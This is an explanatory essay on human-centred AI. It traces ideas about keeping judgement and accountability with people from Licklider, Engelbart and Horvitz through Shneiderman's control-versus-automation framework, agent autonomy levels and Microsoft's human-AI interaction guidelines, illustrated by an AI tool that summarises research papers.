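# Human-centred AI as collaboration: keeping judgement and accountability with people

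## What is meant by AI that collaborates while people keep the judgement?

Human-centred AI is an approach to designing and governing artificial intelligence that aims to extend human abilities and to keep people in control and responsible. Many of its advocates describe the arrangement as collaboration. In one sentence: an AI system works with a person and raises what that person can do, while the person keeps the judgement and the interpretation and remains accountable for the result. Chan (2026), in *SHAPR*, a framework for research students who build software alone with AI assistance, comes close to this wording. Chan describes AI systems as collaborators that augment people "while preserving human responsibility for judgement, interpretation, and meaning-making". Like most writers who use this framing, Chan cites Ben Shneiderman's 2020 framework for combining human control with automation,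 and the 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction by Saleema Amershi and colleagues. (Shneiderman himself rejects the word "collaborator" for a computer.)

That sentence combines three claims that need different evidence. The augmentation claim is that AI should extend people's abilities and not replace them, which can be tested by comparing what people achieve with and without the system. The judgement claim is that people should keep the judging and interpreting, so it concerns who does which part of the work. The accountability claim is that people should answer for the result, which matters mostly when somebody later challenges what they did. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026), the opening chapter of a handbook on the field, lists human augmentation, human-led collaboration and accountability as three of nine guiding principles. Separating them seems right, although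 Xu's definition of augmentation includes not replacing human judgement, so the first two claims partly overlap.

### Forty papers and a hypothesis

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether starting school later improves teenagers' marks. The researcher gives an AI system forty papers and asks for a summary and a hypothesis worth testing. The system returns a two-page summary and the hypothesis that later starts mainly help pupils who travel a long way to school.

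Automation means having a machine carry out all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Here the system has automated the first reading of the papers. Augmentation means using AI to increase what people can do rather than replace them, and *Defining Human-Centered AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2023) defines it similarly. Automating the reading may also augment the researcher, who can now cover in an afternoon a literature that would have taken weeks. But it may replace the assistant whom the researcher would have paid to read the papers. Whether a system augments or replaces people therefore depends partly on whose position one considers. *Understanding Human-Centred AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2025), a systematic review, lists automation and AI autonomy alongside augmentation among the purposes of human-centred AI, so not everyone in the field treats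 automation as something to avoid.

Interpretation means deciding what data, texts or results mean when more than one reading is possible. Some of the forty papers might measure exam marks, some teachers' grades, and some only attendance, so the researcher has to decide whether they all address the same question. If a small rural trial found no effect, the researcher also has to decide whether that counts against later starts or whether the trial was too small to detect one. Judgement means weighing both evidence and aims to reach a decision or claim that one can explain and defend. The researcher uses judgement in deciding that the hypothesis about long journeys has enough support to justify a year's work.

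Chan divides a software project along these lines. The AI system offers alternative framings of the problem, candidate designs, code and summaries of test results. The researcher sets the scope, chooses and justifies the design, interprets the outcomes and identifies their limits. Applied to the forty papers, the division looks roughly like this:

| Step | Production | Judgement and interpretation | What the researcher must later defend |
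|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting papers | Search results, a ranked list | Which studies are relevant and sound | Why these forty and not others |
| Summarising | Two pages condensed from forty papers | Whether the summary is faithful; whether marks and attendance belong together | That each paper found what the researcher attributes to it |
| Proposing a hypothesis | One or more candidates, with reasons | Which candidate is plausible, new and worth testing | Why the evidence favours it over rival explanations |
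| Writing up | Draft text | How strongly to state the claim | The claim as published |

The table's production column often includes hidden interpretation. If the summary groups attendance with marks, someone or something has already decided what counts as improvement, and a researcher who does not notice has accepted that interpretation without judging it. The judgement column is a rule about what the person must do, even when an AI system could produce an answer. For example, a system asked which hypothesis is best will return a ranking and an argument for it. Chan argues for the rule on conceptual grounds, without testing whether researchers who follow it produce better work, and does not cover agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps with little human input between them.

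Accountability needs a narrower definition than its everyday one, and the usual choice comes from public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the researcher, the forum might be a reviewer, a journal editor, an employer or a reader who tries to repeat the work. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information. Publishing every prompt and output would make the work on the forty papers more transparent, but it would not by itself make anyone accountable for it. The actor gives this kind of account after the fact.

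### Licklider, Engelbart and Horvitz

The idea of dividing intellectual work this way is older than most of the technology. In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to record how he spent the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experimental measurements of how well people understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He took several hours to make the data comparable, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. Licklider studied only himself, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate.

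*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed close cooperation between people and computers. People would set the goals and criteria, formulate the hypotheses and perform the evaluations. Machines would do the "routinizable work" between decisions: searching, calculating, plotting graphs, running simulations and testing models against data.

The request about the forty papers already includes work from both sides of Licklider's division between people and machines. Summarising resembles the clerical work he wanted to hand over, but he left proposing hypotheses to people. The division is also less clear than it looks, because making six measurements comparable requires someone to choose a common definition, and that choice can be as much an interpretation as a calculation. Licklider also expected the arrangement to be temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years",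 and he was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do much militarily significant thinking alone by 1980. That would leave about fifteen years for using the symbiosis, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. Licklider was mostly predicting which tasks people or machines would do better. Present-day advocates of human-centred AI make a stronger demand, that people keep the judgement even where a machine could supply it.

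In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962) defined his aim as making a person better able to tackle a complex problem, understand it as well as the purpose requires, and solve it. His example is an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect sketches, looks, adjusts and asks questions, while the clerk draws the views and does the calculations. When the clerk works out that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, the architect decides what to do about it.

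Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person working with artifacts (physical objects, including computers), language, and methods, rather than the computer alone. On this view, the researcher's habit of opening the original paper whenever a line in the summary looks odd is as much a part of the augmentation as the AI system, and a better AI system may do very little to augment someone without that habit. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the tradition of AI as colleague to Licklider and that of AI as tool to Engelbart. The contrast is useful but somewhat overdrawn, because Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague but gave it largely clerical work.

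By the 1990s the practical problem was software that acted without being asked. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research considered when such a program should act, ask the user, or leave the user alone. He set out twelve principles for systems in which either the person or the program may take the next step. For instance, a program should take account of its uncertainty about the user's goals, limit the harm from poor guesses, and let the user start or stop it easily. His test case, LookOut, examined the email a user was reading and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting.

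The decision rule is a short piece of expected-utility reasoning. Let p be the estimated probability that the user has the goal G, here scheduling a meeting. Let A stand for acting, and let u give the value to the user, from 0 to 1, of each combination of action and goal. Then:

- Expected value of acting = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G)
- Expected value of not acting = p × u(not A, G) + (1 − p) × u(not A, not G)

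The expected utilities of acting and not acting are equal when p, the probability that the user wants the action, equals a threshold p\*. If C is the loss from acting when the user does not want it, u(not A, not G) − u(A, not G), and B is the gain from acting when the user does, u(A, G) − u(not A, G), then p\* = C / (C + B). The program should act only when p is above p\*. For example, using invented numbers, if a wanted action is worth 1, a missed one 0.4, rightly doing nothing 1 and an unwanted action 0.2, then C is 0.8, B is 0.6 and the threshold is about 0.57.

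The program can also ask the user, which is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but less useful than a wanted one. If asking is worth 0.8 when the user has the goal and 0.7 when they don't, there are two thresholds instead of one. The program should do nothing below about 0.43, ask between 0.43 and 0.71, and act above 0.71. These thresholds change with the circumstances. For example, an interruption is worse for a user deep in another task, so the program should be surer before it acts. LookOut also let users set the values or the thresholds themselves.

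An AI system could use the same reasoning to decide whether to ask the researcher if studies of attendance belong in the summary, or to guess. But the system would be estimating the probability that the user wants a service, not the probability that the result is correct. The difference hardly mattered in LookOut, because a wrong guess still left the user at roughly the right place in the calendar, with an error that was easy to see and fix. It matters more for a hypothesis about school hours, because a wrong one can look exactly like a right one.

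### How the claims come apart

A person can be accountable without having exercised any judgement, because accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the fact. Suppose the researcher skims the two pages, likes the hypothesis and publishes a paper built on it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) would still hold that researcher responsible. Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* makes humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI assistance, and says authors should carefully review and edit what the AI produced. But the committee leaves it to the authors, not the journal, to determine that everyone named has met the conditions of authorship. The prospect of having to give an account may still make people more careful.

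People can also keep a role in the work without gaining any ability from it. Licklider saw this in the large computer-centred control systems of the 1950s, where the remaining operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called these systems "humanly extended machines" and said they were not symbiotic, because the people in them were there more to help than to be helped. A researcher who only approves summaries is in a similar position.

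Human judgement does not necessarily improve the result. The researcher might read all forty papers, restore a flawed trial that the system had rightly discounted, and end up with a worse hypothesis, despite exercising real judgement and explaining it honestly. Such cases may be common. Tong, summarising meta-analytic evidence, reports that people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone on tasks of judgement and decision, though the combination does better in creating content and formulating problems. If that is right, the case for keeping judgement with people cannot rest only on better results. It needs another justification, and accountability is the obvious candidate.

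Sometimes nobody can tell whether a judgement was the person's or the machine's. Licklider expected their contributions to blend so completely in many operations that analysts would struggle to separate them. He gave the example of a decision for which both had found relevant precedents and the computer then suggested what the person was already inclined to do. A researcher who half suspected that long journeys mattered before reading the same idea in the system's proposal may sincerely but wrongly report having judged the question independently.

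### Why research is a demanding case

The main product of research is a claim, and its value depends on someone being able to say why others should believe it. This makes it harder to check than a calendar entry, which users can correct at a glance, or a finished building, which an architect's client can walk around. Chan argues that researchers who use software are responsible for both the correctness of the program and the validity of the knowledge claims drawn from it. A program can pass all its tests and still contain an assumption that makes the conclusion wrong.

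Publication rules turn this into specific duties. ICMJE requires every author to meet four conditions: contribute substantially to the work, draft it or review it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of it. The corresponding author should remain available after publication to respond to critiques. ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity or originality. In January 2026, it added a section to its recommendations, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* (ICMJE, 2026), which makes humans ultimately responsible for ensuring the accuracy of anything that AI helped to generate. These rules were written for medical journals, but the situation they address also arises in other fields.

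Suppose that a year after publication a reader writes to say that one of the forty papers found the opposite of what the researcher attributed to it. The researcher can reply that the AI system summarised it that way, but this only explains the error. To defend the claim, the researcher must know what the paper found, why it was given the weight it was, and whether the hypothesis holds without it. That requires having read the paper or reliably checked the summary against it. The main benefit of using the system was the time saved by not reading forty papers, and each paper the researcher reopens in order to answer for it reduces that saving.

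## How does Shneiderman argue that control and automation can rise together?

The more of the reading the AI system does, the less the researcher with the forty papers can vouch for. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who founded the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, thinks designers accept trade-offs like this too readily. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that a system can automate a great deal and still give people a high level of control. He thinks designers overlook such systems because they picture control and automation as opposite ends of a single scale.

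### The levels of automation

That picture goes back to 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents, traces the scale to the remote operation of underwater equipment. At level one the computer offers no help. At level four it suggests one course of action, at level five it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. At level seven it acts, then informs the person. At level ten it decides everything without regard to the person. Each step up takes some control from the person, so the scale cannot describe a system that does more and also leaves the person with more control.

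The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) adopted a similar scale of six levels for self-driving cars. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car can handle one function, such as steering or accelerating, and at level 2 the driver can take their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. At level 3 the car takes over safety-critical functions under certain conditions, and at level 4 it performs all of them in certain areas and weather. At level 5 it equals a human driver everywhere.

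Shneiderman objects that both lists make full autonomy look like the natural goal of progress. He has some support from Sheridan himself, who remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected, and from a report for the US Defense Science Board, which called them unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development. Shneiderman also includes his own work in the criticism. In *Human-Centered AI*, his slides for a workshop on human-AI teaming, Shneiderman (2021) traces the one-line picture to the 1986 first edition of his textbook, *Designing the User Interface*.

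The older tradition was more flexible than Shneiderman allows. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens distinguished four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, notes that for Parasuraman and colleagues the right level of automation depends on the function and not on the system as a whole. A designer could therefore automate information gathering almost completely and leave the decision to a person, which already looks like high automation with high control. Shneiderman mentions the four stages but says the underlying message is still that full automation is the goal. That seems too harsh, although his complaint does hold within any single stage, where more automation on the scale still means less human control.

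### Two dimensions and two danger zones

Shneiderman replaces the single line between human control and automation with a two-dimensional graph. Automation runs from low to high on the horizontal axis, and human control runs from low to high on the vertical axis.

Simple devices such as clocks, mousetraps and land mines have little human control and little automation. Piano playing, bicycle riding and baking combine high human control with low automation. People do these things partly to get better at them, so a piano that played itself would defeat the purpose. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers combine high automation with low human control, because nobody has time to intervene. Shneiderman accepts the low control in these devices, but asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring in use.

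Shneiderman usually aims for the remaining quadrant, with high control and high automation, when tasks are complex and poorly understood and their circumstances vary. In one of his everyday examples, a phone camera sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, while the user sees the picture before taking it. If the camera focuses on a nearby bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the person on the screen to refocus.

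He says designers should aim for this quadrant "often, but not always". His central claim is that control and automation *can* rise together, and a few good examples are enough to show this. Showing it for a particular kind of work, such as summarising research, takes separate evidence.

Shneiderman places the dangers at the outer edges of the square, where there is too much automation or too much human control. His main example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it manually. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could have prevented. His remedy is the interlock, which blocks an action under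 dangerous conditions. For example, pilots can engage reverse thrust only after a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

Some later accounts extend these edges to whole quadrants. Xu describes over-automation simply as high automation with low human control, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats excessive autonomy the same way. Taken literally, this description would make every pacemaker a design failure. Shneiderman avoids this mistake, but he doesn't say where along the axis acceptable automation ends. In his account, a good pacemaker differs from MCAS mostly in testing, disclosure and training, which the chart doesn't show.

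The interlock also shows that "control" can mean different things. An interlock reduces control in the sense of the range of things a person can make a machine do. It can still leave intact a person's ability to get the result they intend, because pilots do not intend to reverse thrust in mid-air. Shneiderman generally needs control to mean this ability. A resident with a thermostat no longer tends the furnace but gets the temperature they want, and in that sense has gained control through automation. If control meant taking part in each step, Sheridan and Verplank would be nearly right by definition, since automating a step takes the person out of it.

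### Four designs for relieving pain

The most detailed example in Shneiderman's paper concerns patient-controlled analgesia, in which hospital patients with severe pain give themselves doses of a painkiller. He sketches one design for each quadrant:

| Design | Automation | Human control | What determines the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphine drip bag | Low | Low | A fixed amount at regular intervals |
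| Machine-selected doses | High | Low | Time of day, activity and readings from body sensors |
| Trigger with an interlock | Low | High | The patient squeezes a trigger, within limits |
| Trigger with sensors and machine learning | High | High | The patient asks for more, and the machine chooses a suitable dose |

After each dose, the simple trigger cannot deliver another for a lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes. The device also caps the total dose over one to four hours. Before the cap applies, a 10-minute lockout allows about six doses an hour and a 6-minute lockout about ten.

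Body sensors do not assess the pain a patient perceives, a weakness in fully automatic dosing that more computing power would not obviously remove. The combined design uses the patient's knowledge of their own pain together with the dose history and disease variables that the machine can track. This is probably the best reason in the paper for wanting high control and high automation together.

In that combined design, patients can also find out why the device limits their medication. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of devices, deals with power cuts and other failures, reviews the records and collects data to improve the next generation of devices.

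Shneiderman cites evidence that patient-controlled devices are safe and effective when hospitals design and manage them well. He reports no trial comparing the combined design with the simpler trigger, so its advantage is a reasonable conjecture. It is also unclear whether the combined design gives the patient more control, because the machine now sets the size of the dose, while the patient gains an explanation and better protection. Much of the added control belongs to the staff in the control centre. A single axis for "human control" combines the control held by people whose wishes may conflict, such as a patient who wants more relief and a hospital that limits it.

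### From interfaces to institutions

Shneiderman calls his rules for interfaces the Prometheus Principles. Interfaces should be consistent, so that users can form, express and revise their intent. They should continuously display the objects and actions of interest, and actions should be rapid, incremental and reversible. Users should get feedback on each action, progress indicators and a completion report.

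A lift (elevator) combines human control with automation. The passenger presses a button, which lights up to confirm the request. A display shows which floor the lift has reached, and a tone sounds when it arrives. Algorithms coordinate several lifts, and safety systems keep the doors shut between floors. Firefighters can override the normal operation. The passenger controls very little of the machinery but knows what it is doing and gets to the chosen floor.

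Good interfaces aren't enough for the systems Shneiderman wants, which he calls "reliable, safe and trustworthy". He gives each of these goals its own support:

- Reliability comes from technical practice, including audit trails that work like an aircraft's flight recorder, benchmark tests, and continuing checks on data quality and bias.
- Safety comes from management. Leaders commit themselves to it, staff can report problems, and internal boards review failures and near misses.
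- Trustworthiness comes from independent oversight by regulators, professional bodies that write standards, accounting firms that audit, and insurers that compensate for failures.

He prefers "trustworthy" to "trusted" because people may trust a system that does not deserve it.

Shneiderman left practical guidelines on responsibility, fairness and explainability out of the 2020 paper and developed them later, in a paper on governance that October and in his 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*. His web page introducing the book and the papers, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2022), describes fifteen recommendations for software teams, business managers and the leaders of organisations. The recommendations adapt practices that already work elsewhere. He also thinks certification and regulation can be designed to speed up innovation. The book gives designers alternatives to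 the humanlike robot as a model: "supertools" such as camera controls, appliances that run on their own once set, remotely operated devices such as surgical robots, and control centres.

These proposals considerably strengthen Shneiderman's case, because a person's control over a system often depends on what an organisation did earlier. No cockpit interface could have helped 737 MAX pilots much if nobody had told them that MCAS existed. Some of the outside bodies could also serve as the forum in Bovens's definition of accountability, since a regulator can demand an explanation and impose consequences.

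But many of the practices come from fields where failures tend to be obvious. Investigators open a flight recorder because they know a plane has crashed. If an AI system misreports one of forty papers, nothing may prompt anyone to check the record, and a near miss may never be noticed.

### Are the two dimensions really independent?

Shneiderman lists objective, task-specific measures of control and autonomy as future research. Until those measures exist, a system's position in the square depends on the opinion of whoever places it there. His claim that good design can achieve high levels of both is hard to refute if any design that fails to do so counts as a bad one. His interface principles help somewhat, because an observer can check whether an action is reversible. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) discusses the framework sympathetically but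 calls it "programmatic", meaning that it sets a direction without describing how person and machine would get there.

Some recent work offers partial substitutes for a measure of control. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) proposes assessing shared control by whether users can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect what an agent does. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) classifies automated workflows by whether the model's output triggers an outside action directly, waits for approval or remains a draft. For example, a person keeps control over sending a reply if the model only saves it in the drafts folder. Researchers can observe fairly easily whether a person has the opportunity to intervene, but the person may still not know enough to use it well.

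Shneiderman also names two problems he has not solved. People may lose skills they will need when the automation fails, and they find it hard to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act. He treats these as difficult questions for the future, but they affect whether his two axes are independent. If people get less practice and pay less attention as a system does more, automation lowers their effective control even when every override button stays in place. The size of these effects is an empirical question.

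Another difficulty is that the designs Shneiderman offers as successes are mostly thermostats, dishwashers, lifts and cameras. These have fairly clear goals, and users can usually see within minutes whether the machine has met them. But he says high control with high automation is most needed for complex, poorly understood tasks, where such designs are still at the research frontier. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, uses washing machines and lifts as examples of *non*-AI systems, which follow fixed rules and give predictable results, and contrasts them with AI systems whose behaviour people cannot fully predict. Xu still wants people to keep the final decision, but if Xu's contrast is right, success with lifts tells us little about a system that interprets forty papers.

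### Writing and planning

Suppose the researcher asks for the two-page summary through an interface that follows all of Shneiderman's principles. The screen shows which paper the system is reading, the researcher can undo any edit, and a message confirms completion. The researcher still cannot tell from these features whether the system was right to treat attendance as a form of achievement. The display in a lift shows the floor, which is what the passenger cares about. The researcher cares whether the summary is faithful to the papers, and no display can show that as simply as a floor number.

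More automation also means more checking. Suppose the system makes five choices of interpretation per paper, such as which outcome to report and how much weight to give it. Across forty papers that makes 200 choices, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take the researcher six hours and forty minutes. A better interface might flag the twenty that matter most and cut the review to forty minutes. But the researcher would then rely on the system's selection of those twenty, which is itself a judgement about the evidence. Good design can therefore reduce the conflict between control and automation in this case, perhaps by a lot, but it probably cannot remove it.

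Planning changes the person's role further. When a system chooses the intermediate goals and schedules the actions, the user "shifts from operator to supervisor", as Nielsen writes in *Intent by Discovery*. Supervisors make different mistakes from operators and need different safeguards.

Meanwhile, researchers have returned to the one-dimensional scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for describing agents, notes that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel adapted the SAE levels to AI agents in 2025. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their example is a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises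 a report on demand. As a collaborator, the user can edit a plan the agent drafts and take over its work at any time. The user might delegate the reading but keep the hypotheses and data analysis. When the user is a consultant, the agent leads. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over or edit its output freely.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, so by definition autonomy and involvement cannot rise together. They disagree with Shneiderman partly because he uses "automation" to mean something closer to the amount of work the machine does. But they agree with him on the important point that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond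 Automation*, argue similarly that AI research could put more effort into augmentation, and that its present bias towards automation comes partly from economic incentives and partly from the culture of computer science.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt that users of current AI agents can still exercise their right to intervene. In their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they draw on other people's studies to argue that agents generate plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that users who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. To keep human oversight workable, they want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help people regain an understanding of the work, and organisations to rotate overseers and preserve their skills. Shneiderman could accept nearly all of this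 as human-centred design, but it means that people and organisations must keep working to maintain control as automation grows.

Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it work for longer without approving each step but also interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on a study by the company. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises the study, full automatic approval rises with experience from about 20 per cent of sessions to over 40 per cent, and the rate of interruption from 5 to about 9 per cent. This is roughly the pattern Shneiderman would hope for, with automation and active steering increasing together. But the rates do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments, and those who persist with the tool may differ from those who give up early. Where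 people approve each step, they may do so largely by habit, since users accept 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

*The Control Room for Agentic AI*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, describes a counterpart to the hospital control centre in which people direct several agents that write code, run tests and review results. RISE expects human understanding to replace production capacity as the bottleneck. A nurse can monitor hundreds of pain-relief devices because a few numbers describe the state of each one. Someone supervising agents that do research would need to know what each has assumed, which is much harder to show on a dashboard.

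### Shneiderman on generative AI

Shneiderman still applies the framework to generative AI. In March 2026 he gave a keynote at CHIIR, a conference on how people search for and use information. Shah and White (2026) record in *Report on the 11th ACM SIGIR Conference on Human Information Interaction* that he called generative AI "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed". He thinks the flaws make user control more important. In his abstract for the talk (CHIIR, 2026), he recommends letting people set the scope of a search, for instance by restricting it to their own documents or to a range of years.

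Shneiderman (2026) proposes adding a control panel of buttons, menus and sliders alongside the blank prompt box, so that users can begin with a request in ordinary language and then refine it with the panel. He makes the proposal in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a message to his mailing list a week after the keynote. He points out that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about. A panel would make such options visible, which would help because people recognise an option more easily than they recall one. He believes this would lead users to attempt more ambitious tasks and make their responsibility for the results clearer, but he reports no test of the design.

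A panel could be quite useful for the forty papers. It might show the researcher choices that would otherwise be hidden, such as whether to combine marks with attendance or exclude small trials, before the system acts on them. It would help less with choices that only emerge during the reading, and it would not show whether the finished summary was accurate.

Chirag Shah, one of the conference's chairs, raised a deeper objection in an exchange that Shneiderman reproduces in the same message. Shneiderman had described AI as a tool or "supertool" rather than a teammate. Shah replied that these systems, unlike a hammer, reshape what their users believe they know. This is a problem for any account of control based on getting the intended result, because a researcher can get the requested result and still have been steered if the system's answers shaped what they wanted to find out. Ryen White,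 the other chair, told Shneiderman that he found questions of control especially interesting given AI's emerging ability to carry out long and complex tasks. A panel at the start seems least sufficient for such tasks.

Others have applied the framework to generative AI with less hesitation. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), a framework for training schoolteachers, applies Shneiderman's principle by asking teachers to make the most of what a system can generate without giving up authority over it. The instruction is sensible but assumes that teachers can do both.

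Shneiderman had a version of this argument in the 1990s with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes favoured software agents that would learn users' preferences and act for them, while Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects and can quickly undo their actions. The two are scheduled to debate again on 4 November 2026. The programme entry, UIST's *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), judges that neither side won the earlier debate and that designers absorbed both ideas. Maes remains optimistic about agents, but Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, reports that she thinks "extremely naive" engineers spend too little time on how people and computers interact.

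Shah suggested to Shneiderman that they could get beyond competing frameworks by holding a contest to build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window. Entrants would have to compare their designs with the systems people already use, which Shneiderman has not yet done with his control panel.

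## What do the guidelines of Amershi and colleagues ask of a system?

Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), a team based mainly at Microsoft, published 18 short rules in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. An evaluator can check what a product does against each rule, whereas Shneiderman gives designers a direction but little they can check on a finished screen. The team wrote the rules because AI features break older rules of interface design. Designers used to aim for consistency, so that the same action always had the same result. But a phone's autocomplete may suggest different words after an update, and a search engine may give two people different results for the same query. Errors are also too common for designers to rely on preventing them.

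The 18 guidelines fall into four groups, by when they matter to the user. Eight of them correspond to principles in Horvitz's 1999 paper. The right-hand column below applies each guideline to the tool that summarises forty papers on school hours.

| When | Guideline | In a tool that summarises papers |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | G1 Make clear what the system can do | Lists which parts of a paper it can read |
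| | G2 Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Reports how often its summaries misstate a finding |
| During interaction | G3 Time services based on context | Offers no suggestions while the researcher is writing |
| | G4 Show contextually relevant information | Puts the size of a trial next to its result |
| | G5 Match relevant social norms | Cites papers in the way the field expects |
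| | G6 Mitigate social biases | Avoids stereotypes when describing pupils |
| When wrong | G7 Support efficient invocation | Has a button to summarise any open paper |
| | G8 Support efficient dismissal | Lets the researcher close an unwanted summary |
| | G9 Support efficient correction | Lets the researcher fix one entry without redoing the rest |
| | G10 Scope services when in doubt | Asks whether attendance counts as achievement |
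| | G11 Make clear why the system did what it did | Gives the reason a trial got little weight |
| Over time | G12 Remember recent interactions | Can interpret a follow-up question about "the second trial" |
| | G13 Learn from user behavior | Starts to include sample sizes if the researcher always asks for them |
| | G14 Update and adapt cautiously | Keeps the layout stable as it learns |
| | G15 Encourage granular feedback | Lets the researcher mark a single sentence as unhelpful |
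| | G16 Convey the consequences of user actions | Shows how excluding a paper will change later searches |
| | G17 Provide global controls | Has settings that apply to every project |
| | G18 Notify users about changes | Announces when a new model replaces the old one |

In its announcement *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, Microsoft warns against treating the list as a simple checklist and expects designers to trade some guidelines off against others. For example, a tool that uses a complex model to learn from the researcher's habits (G13) may be unable to show clearly what each action will change (G16).

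### The guidelines that bear on judgement

G1 and G2 are about expectations. For G1, one evaluator praised an activity tracker that lists everything it measures and explains how. For G2, another evaluator gave the top rating to a music service that introduces its suggestions with "we think you'll like". That phrase suggests that the service might be wrong, but not how often. A summarising tool could probably satisfy G2 in the same way, with a line about possible mistakes at the bottom of the screen.

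The researcher needs to know the tool's error rate. If the tool misstates the main result of one paper in twenty, the researcher should expect about two of the forty summaries to be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all forty are right is only about 13 per cent. It would help even more to know which kinds of paper produce most of the errors, such as papers with several outcomes, because the researcher could then check those first.

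Efficient correction (G9) helps people who already know the right answer. When a navigation app is wrong about where a driver parked, the driver can drag the marker to the right place. An activity tracker violated the guideline by letting users delete a step count but not change it. If the summarising tool records a study of attendance as a study of marks, an editable entry lets the researcher fix it in seconds. But the researcher, unlike the driver, has to open the paper to find the mistake. G9 also doesn't cover what follows from a correction. If the hypothesis about long journeys rested on the mistaken entry, the tool ought to revise that hypothesis, but a designer could meet the guideline just by making the text editable.

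Under G10, a system that is uncertain about the user's goals should ask or offer less. Autocomplete does this by showing three or four words instead of inserting one. The summarising tool could ask whether attendance counts as achievement, which would give that choice of interpretation back to the researcher. Like Horvitz's decision rule, though, G10 covers uncertainty about what the user wants, not about what is true. If a paper reports its results so badly that the tool cannot tell whether later starts helped, G10 as worded does not require a warning.

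In a shorter article, also titled *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Vorvoreanu, Amershi and Collisson (2019) describe G10 more broadly. They want an uncertain system to help users complete the task on their own, for instance by fading out or asking for clarification. The tool would then mark the paper as unclear and leave it to the researcher. Read this way, G10 would probably do more than any other guideline to keep interpretation with the person.

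Explanation (G11) works best when it names a criterion that the user can reject. One navigation app labels its route the fastest, so a driver who prefers quiet roads knows to look for another. Another app offered the "best route" without giving its criteria, and an evaluator marked this as a violation. The summarising tool might explain that it gave a rural trial little weight because only sixty pupils took part. The researcher could check that number in the paper and still disagree about the weight, but couldn't check an explanation such as "less relevant".

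G16 and G17 deal with the user's influence over the system. A music service meets G16 when tapping the dislike button brings up a message that the listener will get fewer such songs. G16 covers only consequences for the system's future behaviour, so the summarising tool would have to disclose that excluding the rural trial will rank small trials lower in later searches. It would not have to show whether the hypothesis still holds without that trial, which is the more pressing question for the researcher.

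Global controls (G17) let users set what a system monitors and how it behaves overall. One evaluator faulted an email service because users could only turn its filtering on or off. The researcher would benefit from a standing instruction never to combine attendance with marks, because it would settle a question of method before anyone had seen how the answer affects the result.

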